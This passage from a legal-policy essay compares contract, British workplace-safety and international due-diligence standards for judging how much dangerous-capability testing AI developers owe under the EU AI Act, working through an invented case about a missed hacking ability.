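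The contract allowed Johnson & Johnson to consider ten factors, including risk and profitability, and the company argued that these justified its decisions. In its appeal brief, it complained that the other side's standard "flyspecks individual operational decisions" and makes any difference in how the company treated two devices a breach.

The judges answered that J&J could use the ten factors to choose among reasonable routes to approval, but not to justify actions that predictably undermined it. They contrasted iPlatform with Monarch, another Auris robot. A patient had died in a study of a J&J catheter that Monarch needed for one of its milestones. J&J tried to persuade regulators that no new trial was needed, failed, and missed the deadline. The judges found that it had still kept its promise on that milestone, because it was trying to obtain the approval and had sensible reasons for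 the route it chose.

The trial judge had awarded just over $1 billion. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the award in January 2026 but removed the damages for one milestone, which required a type of approval that regulators no longer offered for the robot's first use. As in *RTI*, the judges would not extend the promise to an alternative that the parties could have written into the contract. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Auris's former owners, reports a final judgment of about $811 million.

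### Measuring a company against similar firms

Two other recent Delaware cases used an outward-facing standard and reached opposite results. In the Court of Chancery's *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2024), Alexion had bought a company developing a drug for autoimmune diseases. It paid $400 million upfront and agreed to pay up to $800 million more as the drug progressed. AstraZeneca took over Alexion in July 2021 and promised $500 million in recurring savings. Alexion ended the drug programme that December, citing clinical trial data on safety, although two experts saw no safety concern in the data.

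The judge found that Alexion had broken its promise to try as hard as a similar company would. She awarded the former owners $130 million for a milestone the drug had already reached. In June 2025 she added more than $180 million for the lack of effort, as Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million for Breach of Commercially Reasonable* (2025) reports. The case was still in the trial court in May 2026, when she ruled that Alexion could recover about $11 million for drug materials that did not meet manufacturing standards.

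Cadwalader's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies “Commercially Reasonable Efforts” in Earn-Out Provisions* explains that Cephalon bought a drug company in 2010 and agreed to later payments of up to $400 million if it reached certain milestones. Cephalon and its successor eventually gave up on the drug. In *Himawan v. Cephalon*, the judge had to decide whether a reasonable company with substantially the same resources and expertise would have continued, and he found no breach (Gibson Dunn, 2024). The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that decision in January 2025 (Price, 2025, *Del. Justices Reject Investor Suit Over Dropped Drug Prospect*).

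A judge applying an outward-facing standard has to work out what a hypothetical company would have done, usually with the help of experts who disagree. With an inward-facing standard, the judge has less to imagine because they can see from the company's own records how it treats the projects it cares about.

### Safety tests and launch scores

The comparison in *Fortis* is the idea from contract law that transfers best to AI testing. Developers also run tests they want a model to do well on, because high scores help to sell it. Many of the techniques that raise those scores, such as better prompts, scaffolding and repeated attempts, also bring out dangerous abilities. If a developer lets its model make 50 attempts at each coding problem for a launch announcement, but only one at each hacking problem for a safety report, it plainly knew how to elicit more in the safety test than it did.

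The AI Office could ask for both sets of records and compare the staff hours, the computing time per task and the techniques each team tried. It could also look at incentives, since the change to employees' bonuses counted against J&J. If engineers earn a bonus for a high coding score but nothing for finding a dangerous ability, they have little reason to keep looking. Nor is a company treating a safety test as a priority if it postpones launches over disappointing coding scores but never to finish the test.

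This approach avoids some of the problems with relying on industry practice. It works even if there are only five developers and they all test badly, because an official needs only one company's records. A developer cannot say that a method was unknown or unaffordable if it used the same method to prepare a launch. It also cannot easily lower the standard, because doing so would mean putting less work into the products that earn its revenue.

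The main difficulty is that much of the work behind a launch score gives the model new abilities instead of bringing out those it already has. A company may spend six months training a model to write better code, but nobody would want it to do the same for attacks on power stations. A fair comparison would leave out training that adds abilities. That training is not always easy to separate, because fine-tuning can both add abilities and bring out existing ones.

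Equal effort is also not always sensible. If a quick test shows that a model is dangerous and the developer applies its strongest safeguards, measuring the danger more precisely may be a waste of money. J&J's complaint about flyspecking is partly fair here too, since a critic could always find some way in which the safety team had less than the commercial team. The Delaware judges' answer would also work for AI. An official should count a difference only if it predictably made the test less likely to find the ability.

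A developer that does careless work on its own launches would pass this comparison too easily. *Bloor* partly addresses this problem, because equal treatment was only the minimum in that case. A regulator could also compare the developer with similar companies, as far as their secrecy allows.

### A duty that nobody negotiated

None of Article 55 of the AI Act, the Code of Practice and SB 53's section on frameworks requires "best efforts" in capability testing. States have a separate duty of "best possible efforts" under international law. "State of the art" must mean more than effort, because the Code requires signatories to "ensure" a certain level of elicitation, and a team that worked very hard with outdated methods could still fall short of it.

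Contract law also depends on what the parties agreed. Auris accepted later payments only because J&J committed to putting great effort into the robots. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026), the judge quoted an earlier description of her task as fulfilling "the parties' shared expectations at the time they contracted". The AI Act is not based on such an agreement, so a court applying it would have to look instead at the legislators' purpose, which includes protecting the public.

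That difference could justify a stricter duty than the one in *Bloor*. Falstaff could consider its own profits because it and the seller had divided the gains and risks of a beer brand. Strangers have not agreed to share a developer's commercial risks, so there is less reason to let the developer save money by testing less thoroughly.

The claimant usually bears the burden of proof, as in *Alexion*, and lack of effort can be expensive to prove. The parties in *Fortis* exchanged more than 1.5 million documents before a ten-day trial. A regulator that can demand records is in a better position than most claimants. It might also want to follow *Bloor* and make a developer justify itself once there is evidence of indifference. But *Bloor* involved a claim for compensation, and shifting the burden this way before imposing a fine would be much harder to defend.

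These cases are probably most useful for deciding whether a developer was negligent, and so whether the Commission can fine it. If the developer worked far harder on its launch scores than on its safety tests, that is good evidence of carelessness. The cases could also apply directly if a developer promised best efforts in a private contract, for instance to a company that builds products on its model. (What a developer tells consumers in public raises different questions.)

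### The invented case as a broken promise

Suppose the developer in the invented case had promised a business customer to use its best efforts to find out whether the model could help with cyberattacks. A judge would want to know how the developer prepared the same model for its commercial launch, but the facts do not include this. If another team had spent two months refining scaffolds and fine-tuning the model to get the best coding score, testing it for 15 business days with prompts and simple tools would look like J&J's treatment of iPlatform. If the commercial team had also used only prompts and simple tools for three weeks, the comparison would help the developer, although the judge could still expect more.

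The reason for the 15-day limit might matter more than its length. If the testers asked for another month and managers refused because of the launch date, the developer was putting its schedule ahead of its promise. The extra $400,000 would not excuse the refusal, since for a large developer that falls far short of the financial disaster described in *Bloor*.

Under the English distinction in *Rhodia*, a promise of best endeavours would probably have required fine-tuning, because fine-tuning was one of the reasonable courses open to the team. It is less clear whether a promise of reasonable endeavours would have required it, since prompts and simple tools might count as one reasonable course. A California judge would ask what a reasonable developer in a similar position would have done. If few such developers fine-tuned their models before testing for hacking ability, the developer could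 compare fine-tuning to the sprinklers that Pedotti did not have to buy.

The developer's best argument is that nothing seemed wrong. The farm's owners in *Gilmore* knew their pump had stopped, whereas a score of 12 out of 60 was well below the alarm level and seemed reassuring. But if fine-tuning an earlier model had produced large gains, the developer would have had a warning much like the stopped pump.

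A committed team would also have looked for recent methods, as a company trying to top a public ranking would. If the developer's commercial researchers were already using the January method in March, the developer could hardly explain why its safety team was not. If the safety team had read the preprint but chosen another method with good reason to think it more reliable, the Monarch ruling suggests that the developer kept its promise even though the choice turned out badly. The team could not have used the rival's secret method or the July method, which was not yet public.

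The customer would still have to show that the poor test caused its loss, and nobody can be certain what a better test would have found. Delaware judges dealt with similar uncertainty in *Fortis* and *Alexion*. As *Calculating Earnout Damages* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes, they multiplied each missed payment by the chance that it would have been earned. A judge who adapted this method might decide that a committed team would have had a 70% chance of finding the ability in March. If finding it then would have saved the customer $10 million, the customer would receive $7 million.

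## The view that testing must go on until more would cost grossly too much

Unlike contract law, British workplace safety law gives a party that is trying hard a clear point at which it may stop. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means taking each further precaution unless it would cost grossly more than it is worth. A developer under the same duty could not stop testing just because it had spent a normal amount or kept up with its competitors. It would have to show that the cost of another month's testing was grossly out of proportion to the danger it might remove.

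### Roofs in mines

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, an underground passage that miners walk along. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner that failed to do so was liable unless it could prove that preventing the failure was not reasonably practicable.

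Lord Justice Asquith described a computation in which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), still bases its guidance to inspectors on these two passages.

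The duty has limits. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a roof fall killed a miner because of slickenside, a rare geological condition that nobody could detect before a fall. The House of Lords did not require the mine's owner to prop up every roof, although this was possible. According to the UK Supreme Court's later summary, Lord Reid relied on the rarity of the danger and the considerable trouble and expense of the props. He also thought the props would not have given anything like complete protection and would have created a false sense of security.

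Lord Reid's last two reasons could help an AI developer, because more testing also gives incomplete protection and another clean result can make a company overconfident. But a better test often reveals a hidden ability, whereas no mine owner could have found slickenside by inspecting more carefully.

### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the phrase to employers in general. Section 2 protects employees, and section 3 protects other people the business may put at risk. Section 3 makes the Act a closer parallel to AI testing than any contract case, because it covers people, such as passers-by, who never agreed to share the employer's risks.

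Breaching these duties is a crime. A judgment published by The National Archives quotes section 40, which requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), the House of Lords held that prosecutors need only prove that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury, without identifying what the employer should have done differently. NZ Criminal Law's *Don’t mention rights* (2008) quotes Lord Hope's statement that section 40 reverses the burden of proof. Lord Hope limited the duty to material risks that a reasonable person would recognise and guard against, not "trivial or fanciful" ones.

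This arrangement would make an AI regulator's work much easier. Once the regulator had shown that a model on sale had a dangerous ability, the developer would have to prove that no further testing was reasonably practicable. But Parliament expressly reversed the burden of proof, and the AI Act has no express provision that does this for fines.

In case C-127/05, the European Commission argued that the British duty was weaker than Directive 89/391 allows. The Directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to their work. The European Court of Justice rejected the claim in June 2007, holding that the Directive does not require no-fault liability and that the Commission had not shown why the British wording fell short. Advocate General Mengozzi had also advised dismissing the case, but McDonald reports in *Being reasonable* that Mengozzi had reservations about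 clauses that give employers a defence on more than technical grounds.

An EU court could therefore adopt the British test without contradicting earlier case law, although the ruling does not require it to. Mengozzi's reservations would apply at least as strongly to Article 55 of the AI Act, which does not mention cost.

### Must the disproportion be gross?

The UK Supreme Court discussed the test in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). Mrs Baker had worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory since 1971. Until 1989 her average noise exposure over a working day was between 85 and 90 decibels, and it damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code had recommended a limit of 90 decibels, though it warned that some people could suffer harm below that.

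She won in the Court of Appeal. According to Old Square Chambers' *Baker v. Quantum* (2009), the judges held that the code might have made the risk acceptable but did not make the factory safe. Ear protectors were cheap and easy to provide, so her employer could not show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and it should have provided them from January 1978.

The Supreme Court reversed this by three to two. The majority held that both "safe" and "reasonably practicable" depend on general knowledge and standards at the time. An average employer could therefore rely on the official code until the late 1980s and had until January 1990 to act. Two companies that had understood the risk by 1983 were potentially liable from 1985.

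Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, also criticised the Court of Appeal for requiring a substantial disproportion, which he called "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires an employer to do what is reasonably practicable. O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, concludes from the case that the disproportion no longer has to be gross. That probably goes too far, because Lord Mance did not need the point to decide the case, Lord Dyson expressly adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but not the remark, and Lord Kerr, dissenting, kept the old test.

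The point is still in dispute. Parklane Plowden reports that in 2020 a man who had fallen from a lorry argued on appeal that the trial judge had wrongly used a simple balance of risk and cost. According to Burges Salmon, a report on British nuclear regulation makes a recommendation meant to give effect to Lord Mance's remark. HSE's guidance still applies the gross disproportion test.

### Good practice first, calculation second

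HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) tells inspectors to start from good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. In most cases inspectors do not calculate costs and risks, and following good practice may be enough to comply. If an accident could harm many people at once and the recognised standards do not fully cover the situation, the company must follow them where they apply, look for other effective measures, and adopt those that are reasonably practicable.

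HSE uses "best practice" for a standard above the legal minimum, whereas the Code of Practice uses it for one below the level that signatories must reach in their evaluations. HSE also warns that a universal practice may not be good practice. However, HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* lists as a fallacy the idea that a high standard becomes compulsory once a few employers have adopted it. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test.) HSE's position on early adopters would have helped the owner of the tugs without working radios.

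When a new technology has no recognised good practice, a formal calculation can help, but HSE does not accept one as the only argument or as a reason to ignore a statutory duty. Where an accident could be very serious, HSE gives sound engineering more weight than claims about the probability of failure.

HSE has no formula for deciding when a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but some of its divisions use rules of thumb. One division traces these to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, a precaution may have to cost more than three times its benefit before a company can refuse it. For risks to the public, the multiple is two if the risk is low and ten if it is high. Safety specialists call this multiple the disproportion factor.

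HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year. With each death valued at about £1.3 million, the expected harm over the plant's 25-year life is £9,283. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000 to remove the danger.

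The guidance also limits which costs a company can count. The company's own finances are irrelevant, so a developer could not justify less testing on the grounds that it was short of money, and a regulator could not demand more just because a developer was rich. If production is only postponed and the company can sell the same goods later, it can count only interest and similar expenses. A developer that releases a model a month late would therefore have to separate delayed revenue from revenue it loses for good, for instance because customers have signed with a rival.

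### The Hand formula

American negligence law has a less demanding calculation. Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the opinion about the tugs, set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was on board. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. A party is negligent if it omits the precaution when

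*B* < *P* × *L*.

If a precaution makes the harm less likely but doesn't rule it out, *P* is the reduction in probability. The British test multiplies *P* × *L* by the disproportion factor, *F*, so a company must take the precaution unless *B* is greater than *F* × *P* × *L*. When *F* is 1, the two tests are practically identical.

The paper *ALARP* tries to resolve the conflict between gross disproportion and ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which justifies a safety measure only if it costs no more than it is worth. An economist can fairly object that spending $10 million to prevent $1 million of expected harm wastes money that could have saved more people elsewhere. HSE answers that a bias towards safety partly makes up for imprecise estimates. That is a good reason for some bias in AI testing, where the estimates are very imprecise, but it does not establish whether the spending limit should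 be two or ten times the value of the harm prevented.

### One more month of testing

In the invented case, another month of testing in March would have cost $400,000. Suppose that after the original 15 business days there was a 5% chance that the model had a dangerous hacking ability that the team had missed, and that the extra month would have cut this to 3%. Suppose also that a missed ability has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and that finding it would prevent that harm. The expected benefit of the month is then

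0.02 × 0.01 × $1 billion = $200,000.

The month of testing costs twice its benefit, so the developer could skip it under Hand's formula. In Britain the result depends on the disproportion factor. At a factor of 2, HSE's figure for low risks to the public, the cost exactly equals the limit, and any higher factor makes the month compulsory.

If the chance of harm is 0.3% instead of 1%, the benefit falls to $60,000. The developer then has to do the extra month only if the factor is above about 6.7.

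| Chance that a missed ability causes the harm | Benefit of the month | Cost divided by benefit | Hand formula | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $600,000 | 0.67 | Test | Test | Test |
| 1% | $200,000 | 2 | Stop | Test | Test |
| 0.3% | $60,000 | 6.7 | Stop | Stop | Test |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | 20 | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The test replaces a vague question about effort with a precise one about probability, but the answer is no more certain. A chemical company can estimate how often plants explode from the record of similar plants, but a developer has no comparable record of how often a hacking ability it overlooked leads to a billion-dollar attack. One honest expert could easily estimate 1% and another 0.1%, and with a factor of 3 or 10, the choice between those estimates decides the case.

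The fall from 5% to 3% is also a guess, and depends on how the team uses the month. If the team had only written more prompts of the kind that had already failed, the chance might have fallen to 4.9%. The benefit would have been $10,000, a fortieth of the cost, so the team would not have had to do the work even under a factor of 10. A month spent fine-tuning the model with the January method could have been worth far more than $200,000.

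### Why use it anyway

The test's main attraction is that it sets a stopping point for testing, which neither "state of the art" nor "best efforts" does. Suppose a second extra month would have cut the chance of a missed ability from 3% to 2.5%, and a third to 2.3%, at the same price. With a 1% chance of harm, the second and third months are worth $50,000 and $20,000, so they cost 8 and 20 times their benefit, respectively. A developer using a factor of 10 would stop after the second extra month, while one using a factor of 3 would stop after the first.

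This standard also doesn't drop when the whole industry tests badly, because the developer compares its testing with the danger rather than with its competitors' testing. The calculation leaves a record, so a regulator who thinks the developer used too low a probability can point to the figure and ask for the evidence behind it.

### Objections to the calculation

A developer can apply this test without knowing the exact probability of harm. It can work backwards from the cost to find the probability at which the extra month of testing becomes worth doing. With a factor of 10, that is 0.2%, so the developer should keep testing unless it can confidently say that a missed ability is less likely than that to cause the harm.

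HSE similarly expects companies to vary their assumptions, and notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, and the company has not already used the most cautious figure, HSE does not regard the result as compelling evidence that the precaution was unreasonable. With a 0.3% chance of harm, the month of testing costs 6.7 times its benefit. If the limit is three times the benefit, the cost is 2.2 times the limit, and an inspector would probably not accept that as a reason to stop.

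This works in Britain because the employer bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the probability remains uncertain. The Commission, however, has to prove an infringement before it can fine a developer, so the same uncertainty would favour the developer.

Extreme harms create a different problem, because the result then depends almost entirely on a tiny probability that nobody can check. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a missed ability causes $1 trillion of damage, the month's benefit rises by $2 million. Even Hand's formula would then require that month, and also the second extra month, which would now be worth $550,000. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the same disaster adds only $2,000 to the month's benefit.

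Lord Hope's exclusion of fanciful risks deals with part of this, since a developer does not have to test for disasters it has no evidence to expect. A court would still have to decide which disasters are fanciful, and AI experts disagree about that more than mining engineers disagree about roofs. But HSE considers one accident that kills ten people worse than ten accidents that kill one each, which supports more testing for such disasters. If a developer believes the 1 in 10,000 figure, restricting the model may be a better remedy than further testing, because HSE does not let a company use a calculation to justify an intolerable risk.

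A third objection is that a test, unlike a prop holding up a roof, only provides information, which makes no one safer unless the developer acts on it. The benefit is $200,000 only if finding the ability would have prevented all the harm. If the developer's safeguards would have stopped only half of it, the benefit is $100,000, and the month of testing costs four times that. If managers would have released the model unchanged whatever the test found, the benefit is zero. The most reckless company would then have the weakest duty to test, which is absurd. A court could avoid this by assuming that the developer would have responded responsibly. It would also have to subtract from the benefit any danger that the testing itself creates.

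More testing is also not always the best use of $400,000, since stronger safeguards on every model might remove more risk for the same money. HSE wants companies to choose the combination of measures that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost, and a developer could reasonably decide that this means less testing and more protection. Under the AI Act, however, evaluation is a separate duty, and spending on safeguards does not release a provider from it.

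O'Leary points out that, after *Baker*, an employer that studies a risk becomes liable earlier than one that does nothing. He suggests, not very seriously, that employers might do better to avoid studying risks. Similarly, a developer that measures how much fine-tuning adds to its models' scores would raise its own estimate of the danger, and so the amount of testing it has a duty to do.

Lord Kerr, dissenting, would have avoided this problem by judging the employers on what they would have learned if they had asked the right question. One of their experts admitted that employers had wanted to know how to comply with the code, not how to avoid foreseeable harm to their workers. A developer that only wanted to know whether its test satisfied the Code of Practice would be open to the same criticism. The majority did not accept Lord Kerr's approach, but his approach suits AI testing better than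 theirs, because developers are far better placed than a small knitting company to find out how their products behave.

### How far it fits the AI Act

The Code of Practice's principle of proportionality resembles Lord Justice Tucker's remark, since the degree of scrutiny rises with the systemic risk. But the Code does not include cost as a factor to weigh against that risk. The GDPR does list cost as a factor, which suggests that EU legislators include it explicitly when they want it considered.

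A developer could still appeal to the general EU principle of proportionality, which bars public authorities from imposing burdens that are excessive for their purpose. A burden can breach that principle by being merely disproportionate, whereas under the British test, which protects workers against companies, the employer must show that the disproportion is gross.

The British test therefore works better as an addition to the Code's requirements than as a replacement for them. HSE would not accept a calculation as an excuse for missing a statutory minimum, and the AI Office could take the same approach. If attackers could realistically fine-tune the model in the invented case, a signatory had to match them, and the $400,000 would not excuse it from doing so. Once the developer had met the minimum requirements, the calculation could help it decide whether a second or third month was worthwhile.

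A developer that had not signed the Code could use the test more freely, for instance to show that it had not been negligent. It would need a record from March of the probabilities it used and its reasons for them. That record might be enough under Hand's formula in an American negligence lawsuit even if it was not enough in Britain, because at a 1% chance of harm the extra month cost $200,000 more than it was expected to save.

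## The view that the duty rises with danger and knowledge

If a developer calculated in March how much testing was worth its cost, and researchers published a better method in July, the calculation would be out of date. International courts have explained more fully than other courts how a duty of effort changes over time. Under the duty of due diligence, a state must use adequate means to prevent harm, and what is adequate depends on the danger and on current knowledge. If Article 55 of the AI Act worked the same way, a developer would have to test its most dangerous models hardest and keep its tests up to date.

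### Pulp mills and genocide

Argentina sued Uruguay at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, for authorising pulp mills on the river that forms their border. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the court found that Uruguay had failed to co-operate with Argentina and with the two countries' river commission while it was planning the mills, but awarded Argentina nothing for the pollution it alleged. A state can therefore breach a duty to inform and consult even if nobody proves that the breach caused damage.

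According to ESIL's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, the judges also said that to protect a neighbour's environment, a state needs appropriate rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including against private companies. Due diligence also requires the state to assess a project's likely effects before approving it.

Three years earlier, the same court had held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. The ICJ quoted the central passage of that judgment in its climate opinion of July 2025. The duty to prevent genocide is an obligation of conduct, because no state can guarantee success in all circumstances. A state must use "all means reasonably available" to it, and a judge has to work out from the facts what those were. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, a chapter on due diligence and AI, point out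 that a state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place. Article 55 has no such condition.

### Measures that expire

A company can mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and the state then has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained this responsibility in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The state has to deploy adequate means, exercise "best possible efforts" and do its utmost to make the company comply, but it does not guarantee that the company always will.

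The judges read "ensure" as requiring only a state's utmost effort, because it seemed unreasonable to blame a state for every violation by a private company. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to "ensure" state-of-the-art elicitation, and a developer might argue for the same reading. But a developer employs its own testers, so it needs that allowance much less.

The judges called due diligence "a variable concept". Measures that are diligent enough at one time may become inadequate as scientific or technological knowledge advances. The duty is also stricter for riskier activities. Searching for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than mining it, so a state has to be most careful about mining.

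The seabed rules had become stricter. The regulations for one kind of deposit required contractors to use the best technology available to them, while newer regulations for another kind required "best environmental practices". This is the higher standard of the two, unlike "best practice" in the EU Code. The judges inferred that states had come to expect more as science advanced. They thought the older regulations should be read in light of the newer ones unless there was a specific reason not to.

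A state has not been diligent if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the evidence is insufficient. The judges linked this to the precautionary approach in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

### The two climate opinions

In May 2024 the tribunal issued an advisory opinion requested by a commission of small island states (ITLOS, *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31*, 2024). It treated greenhouse gases as marine pollution and held that states must exercise "stringent" due diligence to prevent it, because the harm could be serious and irreversible. IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations Under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change* adds that states must base their measures on the best available science. The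 judges allowed for differences in states' capabilities and resources but did not explain how strict "stringent" due diligence must be.

The ICJ adopted the same word in July 2025 and said that states must actively look for the scientific information they need to judge a danger, so a state that could have found out has a poor excuse for not knowing. The judges also expect states to use readily available technology if it can deal with a risk. Cost may be a crucial factor, depending on what the state can afford.

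A state with a strong economy and well-developed institutions has to do more than a poor one, and a state's duty grows as it develops. A state that cannot obtain or act on the relevant science might not be in breach if it fails to take preventive measures. But limited means do not excuse undue delay, and they never exempt a state from the duty altogether.

Both courts wanted judges to decide objectively what diligence requires. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) quotes the tribunal's statement that the duty does not depend "largely on the discretion of a State". A developer under a similar duty could not rely on its sincere belief that it had tested enough.

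In the ICJ passages that Verfassungsblog quotes, a state that complies fully and in good faith with the climate treaties appears to meet most of its general duty to prevent harm. A state outside the treaties that does not co-operate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies are adequate. The Code of Practice distinguishes signatories from other providers in much the same way.

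### Due diligence and AI

Coco and Dias argue that states already owe due diligence over AI under two general duties. First, a state must not let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights if it knows or should know about it. Second, it must prevent significant harm across its borders, a duty that can begin as soon as there is a risk. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that states therefore have to "keep abreast of technological changes and scientific developments".

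Their practical proposals resemble a duty to test. They want states to assess an AI system throughout its life, in repeated cycles of testing and training, and to review an existing weapon whenever its functions change. They also argue that AI's unpredictability does not excuse inaction, because states know about it. This argument is more convincing here than in product liability, because knowing in general that something may go wrong is a good reason to look for the problem but a poor reason to make someone pay for a problem nobody could find.

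Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have an international duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and on precaution, which they consider a general principle of international law. In 2011, the judges of the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only "a trend towards" making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally.

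Other scholars doubt that due diligence reaches this far. Kenny (2023) argues that it is part of specific rules and cannot create duties of its own. He finds that states at the United Nations have agreed only on a voluntary norm for cyberspace. But several governments, including those of Estonia, Finland and France, hold that due diligence binds them in cyberspace too.

### Why a court might borrow it

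Kenny's objection matters less for Article 55, because the AI Act already contains a duty to test. A court would borrow only the explanation of how such a duty changes. That explanation fits the phrase "state of the art", which also refers to current knowledge. It also fits the danger, since a released model can harm people in countries that had no part in deciding to release it.

The duty to look for information would especially help a regulator, because a developer could not excuse its failure to use a better method by saying it had not read about it. Nor could it defend poor testing by pointing to competitors that test equally badly, because the courts measure diligence mainly by the danger and the means available.

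The duty can be graded by risk even though a developer tests a model to find out how dangerous it is, because the developer usually has some indications beforehand. An earlier model may have shown hacking ability, or the new one may have done very well on ordinary programming. Another approach is to grade the duty by stage of release, as with the seabed stages. A developer could run quick tests before its own staff use a model, longer ones before a few customers get it, and the most thorough ones before releasing it, with tools and internet access, to everyone.

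Adjusting the duty to resources is harder to defend for companies than for states. A poor state still has to govern its coastline and population, so it makes sense to ask only what it can manage. But no company has to release a highly capable AI model, and one that cannot afford to test its model properly can wait. The seabed judges had a similar concern. They refused to set a generally lower standard for developing states because mining companies could then have looked for sponsors with the weakest controls. A court should probably demand more of wealthier developers without excusing poorer ones from the minimum.

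### Objections and replies

These duties bind states, and no international court has applied them directly to an AI company. They can still reach companies through contracts and national law, as they do in seabed mining. The newer seabed mining regulations include a standard contract clause under which the mining company itself must prevent pollution "as far as reasonably possible", using a precautionary approach and best environmental practices. ITLOS held that sponsoring states must impose precaution on companies through their own law even where the standard clause omits it. The EU could have done the same for AI testing by writing due diligence into Article 55, but it chose "state of the art" instead.

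Another objection is that the three opinions on the seabed and climate change are advisory, and it is easier to call a duty stringent when no defendant is in court. The ICJ expressly declined to decide whether any particular state had broken the law, and EJIL: Talk!'s *“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* notes that the tribunal left out the consequences of a breach. However, *Pulp Mills* and the genocide case did involve defendants, and both lost on at least one point. All of these decisions are only analogies for a court reading the AI Act.

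A bigger problem is that the judges list the relevant factors but seldom say how much care would have been enough. Impact assessments are the closest equivalent to AI testing, and the ICJ leaves each state to decide what an assessment must contain, given the project's size and likely effects. A court that looked to international law for how thorough a test must be would find much of the answer left to domestic law.

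Supporters can reply that courts can still identify missing steps by asking whether a developer searched for new methods, assessed the danger before release, kept monitoring afterwards and used the tools it had. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to Switzerland's climate policy, reviewing it as a whole without treating every shortcoming as a breach. Such a review would expose a developer that hardly tried, but it would not settle a dispute between two competent experts over whether another month of fine-tuning was needed.

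Sometimes no assessment is good enough. *Corporate Responsibility and Deep Seabed Mining* argues that scientific uncertainty and the weakness of the seabed's regulator undermine any assessment of mining, and calls for a precautionary pause. Similarly, a developer that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous might have to add safeguards or delay the release, because even its best efforts would not protect anyone if the test were unreliable.

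### The invented case and the duty to test again

If criminals used the model to shut down a power company in another country, the defendant under international law would be the developer's home state. Judges would examine whether that state had suitable laws on AI testing and enforced them. An EU member state could point to the AI Act and the AI Office's powers. A state with no such rules would have a weaker defence, though it might argue, as Kenny does, that due diligence in cyberspace is voluntary.

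If a court held the developer to the same standard, the March test would probably fail. The developer had to look for relevant research, and the January preprint was public and concerned the ability the developer was testing for. The preprint was a plausible indication that prompts could miss hacking ability, even if one untested paper might not make a method "readily available technology". A diligent developer would have tried the method, used ordinary fine-tuning or allowed for a much larger error. The $400,000 would not be a serious obstacle for a company of its size.

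The rival's secret method was not available to the developer. But the ICJ expects states to pursue technical co-operation and share what they know, because their ability to prevent harm depends on it. A similar duty would press the rival to publish, whereas under product liability law it benefits from keeping the method secret. The Code makes sharing voluntary, however, so a court could hardly read such a duty into it.

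This reading differs most from the others on the July method. The model was still on sale, so the developer was still creating the risk, and a test that had been good enough in March could stop being good enough in July. The developer would then have a new duty to review its result, whether or not the test had been adequate in March.

A sensible limit on this duty is to repeat the whole test only when a new method could change what the developer does. If a useful method appeared each month and each retest cost $400,000, retesting one model every time would cost $4.8 million a year. Suppose the developer had used a weaker form of fine-tuning in March and the model had solved 28 tasks. A method that typically added five more could take it past the alarm level of 30, so the developer should retest promptly. If the developer had instead used the January method and the model had solved 36, it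 should already have strengthened its safeguards or withheld the model, and a July score of 41 might change little.

On the actual facts, the developer had a score of 12 from prompts and simple tools, and by July two papers suggested that such a score could be far too low. It should then have started a retest. No court has said how quickly a developer must retest, but a few weeks to study the method and a month of testing would have taken it to about September, when outsiders published their results. The developer would have a good defence against a charge of undue delay if it was halfway through a retest by then, but very little defence if it had not begun.

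## The view that developers are bound by what they said they would do

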